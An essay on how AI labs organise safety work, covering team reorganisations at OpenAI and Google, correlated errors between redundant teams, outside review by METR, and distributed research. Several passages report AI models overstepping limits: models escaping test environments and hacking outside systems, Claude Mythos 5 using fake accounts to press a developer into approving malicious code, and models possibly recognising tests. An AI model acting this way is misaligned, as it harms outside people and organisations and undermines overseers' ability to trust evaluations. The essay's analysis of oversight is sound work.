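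The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. OpenAI has advertised its research job on the safety of AI self-improvement as a Preparedness role, which supports the denial a little, though job pages often lag behind reorganisations. Jain was interim head of Safety Systems in July, but in August the spokesperson called her "our head of safety".

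TNW's main objection is that no single team now has an overall view, and this holds whichever side is right about the label. It might matter because, that summer, some of OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* stressed that the reported closure came soon afterwards. The timing doesn't show that the attack caused the change, and Chen's wider reorganisation was already under way in early July.

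The attack is more informative as an example of a danger that crosses subjects. A cybersecurity specialist would want to know how the models broke into another company's systems, while somebody who studies AI systems acting on their own would ask why they left the test environment. Each could judge the risk in their own area tolerable, because a model that hacks well but stays in its test environment is manageable, as is one that escapes but can't hack. The danger came from the combination, which a specialist writing about only one of the two behaviours may leave out.

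The case for specialists is still good. A biologist can tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, which a general expert on catastrophic risk probably can't, and the need for such expertise grows as the models improve. Jain could combine the three sets of results herself if she has time to read them closely, but she also has the rest of Safety Systems to run. A small group under her that looked only for combinations of risks would meet the objection with few extra resources, and OpenAI could keep the division by subject.

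### Google's responsibility team

Google also said it was bringing safety staff together when it decided in August 2026 to move its responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs. But the move put the team closer to Google's lobbyists than to the people who build its models. The transfer did not include the AGI safety team.

The responsibility team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. These details come from Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises reporting by Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen the internal email announcing the move. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

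Staff told their managers they were concerned about independence and access. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES reported that the transfer was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September. DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power over Google's AI work was already shifting to California.

The refused requests suggest that some of the people who knew the work best thought they could do it better near the researchers. They may also have preferred DeepMind for its prestige or better research jobs. Google had an ordinary reason to refuse, because a team that loses its most sought-after members while moving to a new department may not be able to do its job there.

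OpenAI's safety staff are close to the models but answer to the people who build them. Google's testers no longer answer to the model builders, which might make it easier to criticise Gemini, but they may see less of it. They also have a new conflict of interest, because their organisation is responsible for persuading governments that Google handles AI responsibly. If a tester found that a new version of Gemini gave useful advice on making a nerve agent, the organisation would have strong reasons both to get the fault fixed and to keep the finding quiet.

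Google made a similar move in 2022, when it put another group, known as RESIN, into the compliance unit of global affairs. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google called this "more centralized governance across all Google product areas", while some members feared that their work would tilt towards protecting Google instead of preventing harm to consumers. Google later restructured RESIN, which added to its staff's worries. The responsibility staff who joined DeepMind in 2024 and those who left it in 2026 may be largely different people. But Google justified both moves by the benefits of bringing people together, and each move also took some people further from colleagues they had been working with.

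The latest one divides Google's testing for severe risks between two organisations. DeepMind's AGI safety researchers have contributed the tests for stealth, while the people who test whether models can help with weapons now work in global affairs. Somebody has to combine those results before a release, much as Jain has to at OpenAI.

Google could address the concern about access without reversing the transfer by promising the responsibility team every version of Gemini that the AGI safety team gets, on the same day. It would be harder to reassure staff about their independence while the organisation that lobbies for Google also employs the people who look for dangers in Google's models.

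## Whether separate teams make separate mistakes

A lab that funds a second alignment team is betting that the two teams won't fail for the same reasons. If each has a 20% chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% when their chances are independent, but only 20% when one team's failure means the other fails too.

A correlation, ρ, measures where two teams fall between those extremes. It is 0 if one team's failure reveals nothing about the other's chances, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. When each team succeeds with probability p, the chance that both fail is:

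(1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of two independent failures, and the second is the extra risk from correlated errors. With p = 20% and ρ = 0.5, both teams fail 64% + 8% = 72% of the time, so at least one succeeds 28% of the time. The second team adds 8 percentage points instead of the 16 it would add if their failures were independent. A correlation of 0.5 halves what the second team adds, whatever the value of p.

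Correlation does more damage when the teams are checking a model for dangerous flaws. Suppose each team misses 10% of them. If the teams' misses were independent, only 1% of the flaws would get past both teams, but with ρ = 0.5, 5.5% would. The lab would do slightly better with a single team that missed 5%.

| Correlation (ρ) | At least one of two attempts succeeds | Both checkers miss a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
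| 0 | 36% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.1 barely affects the search for a method, but it nearly doubles the share of flaws that both checkers miss.

The correlation can also be negative. Suppose one team's method works only if models reason honestly in writing, and the other's works only if they don't. The teams can't both succeed, so if each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that one of them succeeds is 20% + 20% = 40%. A lab therefore has a reason to choose approaches that depend on different assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for alignment teams, but two computer scientists measured something similar for programmers in the 1980s.

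### Twenty-seven programs from two universities

In N-version programming, engineers give one specification to several programmers, run all of their programs at once and accept the majority's answer. Airbus used a version of this on the A310, where two separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps and the system disconnected if they disagreed. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tests whether they do.

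Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

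Individually, 23 of the 27 programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Having two sites didn't prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common appeared at both universities. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of them too. If the two had been independent, they would probably never have failed together. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59. They were the worst pair with one program from each university. More than three quarters of such pairs never failed together, partly because some programs never failed at all.

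Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Even the student who had worked most on systems of this kind made several of the same mistakes as other students.

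About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might catch one person's unusual mistake more easily than a common misconception. If so, the errors that survive a lab's ordinary testing are the ones a second team is most likely to repeat.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

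The result probably also applies to alignment teams that face the same hard question. Even teams in London and San Francisco could both assume that a model has no hidden aim because it behaves well in every test. But alignment teams can differ far more than the 27 programs did, because they don't have to follow one specification. One team can work on debate while the other changes how the lab rewards its models.

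Shared mistakes are also harder to detect in alignment. Knight and Leveson could recognise a shared failure because they had a reference program with the right answers. No lab has an equivalent for a model more capable than its overseers. If two teams agree that such a model is safe, the lab can't tell from their agreement whether both are right or both have missed the same problem.

### What two teams in one company share

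Two teams in the same company usually share far more than the students did. The table gives hypothetical examples of mistakes this could cause and ways a lab might avoid them.

| What the teams share | A mistake both could make | A way to separate them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Both use the same model to grade answers, and it overlooks the same kind of lie | Have one team use another company's model |
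| Data | Both search a set of records that lacks the worst cases | Let each team collect its own records |
| Managers | Both drop an approach that their boss thinks is hopeless | Give one team a budget the boss doesn't control |
| Incentives | Both accept weaker evidence in the week before a release | Ask somebody outside the company to judge |
| Recruiting networks | Both hire people who learned the same assumptions from the same supervisors | Recruit from other fields |

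Anthropic's search for security incidents missed one because it didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

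A second internal team that started from the same 141,000 transcripts would have missed the fourth incident too, however carefully it read them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR didn't spot the gap, but Anthropic might not have noticed it if it hadn't had to prepare material for an outsider.

### Nine copies of Claude

Copies of one AI model have more in common than any two human teams, so they are an extreme test of whether researchers working in parallel can avoid duplicating one another's work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one alignment problem at the same time. The copies had to find out how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on in 2023.

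A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Each copy had started from a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some of the training data more weight. When the researchers left the suggestions out, the copies soon settled on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They made slower progress and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it was still almost three times the human score. Nine researchers who think alike can evidently do good work, but they will explore fewer ideas than nine who think differently.

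The copies did much worse with more detailed instructions, which came from a large pool of specific ideas Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas were also about self-training. A lab that wants its second team to think differently may therefore do best to give it a different direction and let it work out the details.

The copies weren't independent, because they shared their findings and code. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings, and the best was to put everyone's findings into each copy's workspace. So the experiment supports trying different approaches while communicating a lot, at least when the approaches can be scored quickly. But a checker who has read the first team's conclusion is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

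Different starting points also couldn't correct a weakness in the task. All nine copies were trying to raise the same score on the same small models. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, it made no significant difference. Anthropic thought this might reflect the limits of an early trial, but also warned that the copies tend to exploit quirks of their models and data.

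In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, and they mostly converged on methods already popular in the research literature. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique. The agents still closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Convergence is fine if the popular technique works, but if it has a fault that the tests don't reveal, nearly every proposal has the same fault.

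Cost used to be one of the main objections to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. AI may also make a second attempt at alignment research cheaper, but it doesn't make that attempt independent of the first.

### When a second team makes the first less careful

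The correlation formula treats each team's error rate as fixed, but people may work differently once they know somebody else is doing the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be the insider who defeats all the others. Guards might also leave the work to one another, which Sagan called social shirking, and managers who felt safer might take bigger risks.

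The first team might spend less time on a doubtful result because it expects the second to repeat the test, and the second might skip obvious checks because it assumes the first has done them. Suppose a team working alone misses 10% of flaws, but each of two teams misses 25% because it relies on the other. If their errors are independent, about 6% of flaws get past both, which is still better than one team alone. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, about 16% get past both, which is worse than one team alone.

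Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought the same issues arise in almost any decision about how many people to assign to safety-critical work. He also described Sagan's analysis as theoretical, and it doesn't measure how much people shirk. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation from Sagan's three ideas and found support for two of them. In the simulation, shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence did not make the system backfire. The simulation is better evidence that the argument is coherent than that real guards or researchers behave this way.

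A lab could measure how often its own teams make the same mistakes. It could plant 100 flaws in a model, have each team search without seeing the other's results, and record which flaws each one missed. If each team missed ten and their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same flaw about once. If both missed the same five or six, that would suggest a correlation of about 0.5. The teams would also have less reason to shirk, because their manager would know what each had missed. Anthropic's stress-testing team already builds deceptive models that could supply some of the planted flaws. The estimate would apply only to flaws that people know how to plant, and the teams' mistakes may be more correlated on flaws nobody has thought of.

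### Whether outsiders are more independent

An outside body has its own managers and doesn't profit from a release, so it can avoid some errors that two internal teams would share. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each investigated an incident from the institute's tests. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. At one point it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code.

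The two investigations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they realised they were in a test. The disagreement matters because there is less reason to trust the tests if the models recognised them.

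In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), METR also separated the conclusion from the reasons for it. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The report argues, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

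In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A careless reviewer might also have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so the different reasons are better evidence of independent thought than the agreement. The reasons also affect how long the conclusion will hold, because if the risk is low only while the models can't do much harm, it may rise with the next model.

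However, METR depended on Anthropic for its information. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, so they could question its reasoning but would have struggled to notice missing facts. METR (2026) had worked under similar limits in September, when it assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. By November, it had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish less of the evidence.

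| Month in 2026 | METR's main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September | Scores, answers and an interview supplied by Anthropic, plus a few tests of METR's own | Could review and edit it, subject to METR's approval |
| October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| November | Extensive private data | Could redact it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

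Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their own work. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement much as METR had relied on Anthropic's. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and some were unwelcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

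In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and a place to work. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. The six will depend less on what Anthropic chooses to show them, but if they work beside Anthropic's staff every day, they may pick up the staff's assumptions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disclosed that Anthropic had shown METR its stress-testing team's draft review that year, which already created some risk of this. METR could reduce the risk by writing down its own conclusions before reading anyone else's.

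Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent at all. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with employees of some of those companies. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also argues that some of METR's funding can be traced to investors in Anthropic, that its staff of about 35 can't watch a company of thousands, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

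The friendships and funding haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public, so the stronger objections are that METR lacks the staff to investigate everything and that a reviewer who could lose access has a reason to be tactful. An internal team has the same weaknesses to a greater degree, because the company also sets its budget and pays its salaries.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, published in September, Benton (2026) explained his move to METR. He had helped run the experiment with nine copies of Claude, and Hubinger had been his manager. He wrote that many of his colleagues were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building", but that competition pushes every frontier lab to invest too little in safety. If he is right, two internal teams could both identify a problem correctly and still be unable to make the company slow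 down, even if they worked at separate sites.

Benton wants independent checks so that the public can see what is happening inside the companies and political pressure can change their incentives. His move helps METR understand how Anthropic works, though it also gives METR another of the personal ties that Gyges objects to.

Outside checks also depend on what employees can tell the evaluators. Staff on either team who aren't sure what they may disclose will probably say too little. Clear written rules on disclosure would make it easier for them to report a problem.

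## What distance and a shared model cost

Google merged its two AI groups in 2023, but the researchers kept working in London and Mountain View, California. The distance complicated decisions and frustrated staff in both places, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. By August 2026 Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, had moved there earlier that year. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important AI coding effort, had also moved from Britain to California.

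Bloomberg described Google's AI work as a whole and did not mention its alignment teams. Google said London remained an important hub for its AI talent and ambitions. It had recently unveiled a new office there, where Hassabis will stay and work on AI strategy.

In an interview from earlier in 2026, transcribed by the Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Jeff Dean, then one of Gemini's leaders, said that having large teams eight hours apart was "never a recipe for easy collaboration", though he thought Google had handled it well. Before the merger, Dean had written a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to split Google's best ideas and computing power among teams that weren't really collaborating. Google dealt with the separate teams in 2023, but left the distance that Bloomberg's sources objected to for another three years.

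Distance may not be the main reason for the move to California. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, when Google still had researchers on both continents. Anthropic then pulled ahead, and in April Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster. A company that has fallen behind might bring its leaders together whether or not distance had slowed it down.

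The move still matters to safety researchers in London because oversight of Gemini went to California with Kavukcuoglu (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). A London researcher who wants to change how Gemini behaves is now more likely to need a decision from someone in California, whose working hours barely overlap with hers.

### One shared hour

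London is usually eight hours ahead of California. If both offices work from 9 to 6, their days overlap for one hour, the last in London and the first in California. The overlap is two hours for three or four weeks a year, when only one of the two countries has changed its clocks.

Say a researcher in California wants to start a training run and at 11 a.m. asks a colleague in London, where it is 7 p.m., whether some of the data is safe to use. He replies at 9 the next morning, and she reads his answer when she gets to work, 22 hours after she asked. If he has misunderstood the question, she has an hour to reach him before he goes home, and if she spends that hour in a meeting, she loses another day. In a shared office they would probably have settled it in ten minutes.

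The time difference can also be useful. Dean told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he liked waking up to results from his colleagues in London. A team in California could finish a model in the evening and have test results from London by morning. The eight hours cause little delay when work changes hands once a day, but a lot when a problem takes ten short conversations to solve.

### Fewer conversations, more repeated work

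Splitting a team also reduces the number of pairs of teammates who might need to talk to each other. A team of 30 has 435 possible pairs (n(n − 1)/2 for n people), while two teams of 15 have 105 each, or 210 in all. The other 225 pairs have one person on each team.

If every pair in the team of 30 talked for ten minutes a week, the conversations would take 145 hours of staff time, about 12% of everyone's 40-hour week. Two separate teams of 15 would spend 70 hours, saving 75 hours a week, nearly the time of two full-time researchers.

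Conversations within those 225 pairs are also how people find out what their colleagues have tried. If two researchers in London spend two weeks on an experiment that the California team ran in the spring, the lab wastes 160 hours, slightly more than the split saved in that time. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. A weekly list of experiments that both teams read would catch many of the repeats and take far less time than 225 conversations.

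Two teams that are supposed to check each other benefit from talking less. The lab wants each team to know that both are testing the same model, but not what the other has found.

### Delays between offices

*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) measured how distance affected the speed of software development in two departments of Lucent, a telecommunications company. The study covered every change the departments made to their software over two years and timed each one from its first edit to its last.

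| Offices | Changes | Average time when everyone was at one site | Average time across sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, Germany and India | 2,227 | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| Ireland and the American Midwest | 4,974 | 7 days | 18 days |

In both departments, work across sites took about two and a half times as long as work at a single site. Time zones probably don't explain all of the delay, because the first department's two largest offices, in Germany and Britain, were only an hour apart, while the second department's sites in the Midwest and Ireland were six hours apart.

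Herbsleb and Mockus also surveyed staff in the first department. About twice a month, people had to wait for information or a decision from their own site, and they waited on another site about as often. The local delays lasted 0.9 days on average and the distant ones 2.4 days. The staff talked to most of their local colleagues at least once a day and to most of their distant ones less than once a week. They said they helped overloaded colleagues equally at both sites, but that distant colleagues were less willing than local ones to help them.

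Work across sites involved more people, and changes that involved more people took longer. Once the researchers accounted for the number of people, the size of each change and how much of the software it touched, having more than one site no longer predicted a longer wait, so the delay wasn't a direct result of distance. Perhaps an engineer who doesn't know the right expert overseas recruits two others who each know half of what she needs. Herbsleb and Mockus offered several explanations of this kind and called them speculative.

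If they are right, distance still causes the problem, but a lab can reduce it by telling people whom to ask, without closing an office.

The Lucent figures are at best a rough guide for an AI lab. They come from engineers in the 1990s who relied on email and the telephone and didn't all share a first language. Changes that needed two sites may also have been harder in ways the records didn't capture. The figures therefore don't show that moving half of a lab's alignment researchers abroad would make their projects take two and a half times as long.

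Slower work isn't necessarily worse. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared parts of Windows Vista written by distributed teams with parts written by teams in one place, and found little difference in how often they failed after release. The Lucent result is more relevant when a lab needs a fix before next week's launch, and the Vista result when it has months to build a reliable monitor.

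### Research across distance

Distance may hurt research more than software, because much research happens before anyone can write down exactly what needs doing. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied 62 scientific collaborations that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. According to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, while those whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many as the others. Bringing the researchers together in person helped slightly.

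*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), a larger study of 491 projects, found that coordination predicted results such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing on knowledge mattered most. This supports giving each site clear ownership of its work, although well-run projects may be better at both coordination and research.

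Two universities are more separate than two offices of one lab. Cummings (2010), in *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, lists effects of distance such as less informal conversation, more misunderstandings and more local distractions. He treats differences between institutions, such as their rules for promotion, as a separate problem. DeepMind's staff in London and California face the problems of distance but largely avoid the institutional ones, so a second site probably harms a lab less than the university results suggest.

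Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, studied a much larger sample of about 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They measured how often the work was "disruptive", meaning that later researchers tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. By this measure, the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA is among the most disruptive ever published.

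Teams were less likely to produce disruptive work as the distance between their members grew from zero to more than 600 kilometres. But much of the difference disappeared when Lin and colleagues compared the same authors and accounted for field, period, team size and several other factors.

| Work | Same city | Distant | Same city, after adjustment | Distant, after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
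| Papers | 28% | 22% | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents | 67% | 55% | 58.2% | 56.5% |

The adjusted gap for papers is 0.9 percentage points, about one extra disruptive paper in every 110. That is a small loss if the second site lets a lab hire much better people. Disruption may also be the wrong measure for an alignment team, because it isn't the same as usefulness. The 2001 paper on the human genome, for example, scored slightly below zero on disruption. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average in their first five years.

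Lin and colleagues' stronger evidence about who does what comes from a smaller set of papers, for which they used the authors' own statements of their contributions. When scientists switched from working in one place to working remotely, the share who helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, but the share who performed experiments barely changed. Junior researchers seem to lose the most. In remote teams, two authors with similar numbers of citations conceived the research together 33% of the time, compared with 23% when one had vastly more citations than the other. In teams at one site, the difference in citations hardly mattered.

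A recruit in London whose senior colleagues are all in California may end up running experiments for them. A lab could avoid this by putting some of its senior alignment researchers in each place.

Some projects also justify the trouble of working with a distant colleague. *Expertise and Collaboration in the Geographically Dispersed Organization*, which draws on 493 projects at a professional services company, argues that managers avoid staffing a project across sites unless they need a distant expert to satisfy the customer, and that dispersed projects earn more when people's expertise better matches the work. If only one person at a lab understands how to attack a certain kind of monitor, the team that built the monitor should want her help wherever she lives.

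Most of these studies concern people doing one piece of work from several places, so they are stronger evidence against splitting one alignment team between two cities than against having two teams that each stay in one city. Google's AGI safety team is split this way, hiring for the same research plan in San Francisco and London. Two independent teams would wait for each other much less, but if both wanted to change Gemini, they would still have to work with the same developers.

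### A hundred requirements and one model

Shah doesn't think DeepMind's AGI safety team is short of ideas. "We have a lot of ideas, we know what we need to do," he told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025. He thought implementing them was harder. Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google.

His explanation is that for each version of Gemini, however many teams work on it, Google has to produce one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and one system for running them. The hundred or so requirements on Gemini therefore interfere with one another. For instance, if adding examples of honest answers to the training data makes the model worse at something unrelated, researchers can't use those examples, even if they also make the model more honest.

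Small risks add up quickly when there are so many requirements. If a safety change had a 1% chance of damaging each of the other 99 requirements, independently, it would damage at least one of them 63% of the time. The builders could add five changes at once, but if the model then got worse at arithmetic, they would have to work out which change was responsible. This is presumably part of why Shah says DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time.

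Herbsleb and Grinter described a similar difficulty in a case study of a software project spread over several sites. The hardest part was integration, when the sites had to fit their finished pieces together, and the loss of informal contact made it much harder. Teams changing Gemini have to integrate their work from the start, because the model has no separate pieces for them to finish first.

Dean told Patel that training a model was a "monolithic process" full of trade-offs. For example, adding data in more languages could leave less room for code. He would prefer a model made of modules that small groups could improve separately, so that 100 teams around Google could work on it at once. Noam Shazeer, another of Gemini's leaders, liked the idea but pointed out that complete training runs are easier to compare when each starts from scratch.

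A modular model would help a team that works on the programming language Haskell or on the languages of Southeast Asia, which were Dean's examples. It might help alignment less, because a model can keep most of its Haskell in one module but needs to be honest in all of them.

### How a second team can lengthen the queue

If Shah is right, the lab already has more good ideas than it can use, and a second team that produces more of them may add little. Say Gemini's builders can add three safety changes to each release, and Google releases a model every two months. One alignment team that finishes three changes per release will never have to wait. If a second team also finishes three, three are left over each time. After a year, 18 changes are waiting, and a new one will take another year to reach the model. By then, the model may no longer have the problem that the change was meant to fix.

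The second team can still improve the result if someone chooses well among the proposed changes. Suppose each change is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100.

| Arrangement | Proposed per release | Made per release | Average value of the changes made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One team | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| Two teams, with a random choice | 6 | 3 | 50 |
| Two teams, with the best three chosen | 6 | 3 | 71 |

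An increase from 50 to 71 would be well worth having. But the lab would get it only if somebody could tell which changes are best before the builders try them in Gemini, and unexpected side effects make that difficult. The lab might test all six on a smaller model first, though a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, as one of the best methods from the nine copies of Claude did. If AI keeps making ideas easier to produce while each model has room for only a few changes, choosing between ideas will matter more than having another team to come up with them.

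A second team could shorten the queue if its job was implementation. Shah wanted more software engineers on his own team for this reason. Such engineers would probably be most useful near Gemini's builders, which is a better argument for a group in California than for a second research plan. They would help if changes are waiting for someone to write and test the code, but much less if the delay comes from a limit on how many full tests the builders can run before a release.

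Faster releases make the limit tighter because they leave less time to find out what a safety change has broken. Chen also blamed them for OpenAI's coordination problems. Shah thinks most AI companies probably face the same kind of constraints as DeepMind. But he knows DeepMind best, and he has an interest in explaining why his team's work doesn't reach the model faster. Outsiders can't check how many proposals are waiting or how long they wait.

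### Work that can skip the queue

Much of an alignment team's work doesn't have to go into the model's weights. Shah told 80,000 Hours which kinds of outside research were easiest for a company to adopt, and the same kinds are easiest to adopt from a second internal team.

| What the team produces | What it takes to use it |
| --- | --- |
| A filter outside the model | Google can update it after release and aim it at particular prompts |
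| A monitor | It can run alongside the model and alert staff |
| A test | It measures the model without changing it |
| Training data | It is easy to add, but must not make the model worse at other things |
| A method that combines readings of the model's internal activity with changes to the software around it | Many teams have to change their systems together |

Filters and monitors also have drawbacks. If a safety check runs after the model writes its answer and before the user sees it, the user waits longer. Shah called a long series of such checks "probably a nonstarter". He also said that filters can't solve every problem. A filter might block an answer about nerve agents, for example, but it can't make a model inclined to report its own mistakes.

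Some tests are also tied to the release schedule. Shah dislikes requiring every test before a launch, because that pressures testers to make the tests fast. Abilities tend to grow fairly steadily, so DeepMind can rely on an earlier model's test results for dangerous abilities if it sets the warning threshold low enough to leave a margin. A London team could run those tests on its own timetable. But it would still need the nearly finished model to test for an inclination to misbehave, and the eight-hour time difference would matter again.

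A second team has the most freedom in exploratory research. It can study why debate fails or try a new training method on a small model without asking Gemini's builders for anything. Even if most of its projects fail, the failures take up no places in the queue, because the team asks for a place only when it has a method worth using, which could be years later. A team that looks for faults in other people's methods can also free up places by showing that a change the builders were about to make doesn't work.

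Shah said his own team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. It is already considering what to do when researchers can no longer learn much from a model's written reasoning, which he guessed would happen in about four years. But he thought it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have identified every problem with superintelligence in advance, so he prefers to deal with many of them as they appear.

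He also said that current models haven't really tested his original worry about how people will supervise systems whose arguments they can't follow. Today's methods work fairly well on today's models, but he didn't think that was much evidence about the later problem. DeepMind may therefore have more ideas than it can use for the next Gemini and too few for a model much more capable than its overseers. A second team working on the later problem wouldn't need a place in the queue for years, but it would need managers who didn't judge it by how many changes it made to Gemini.
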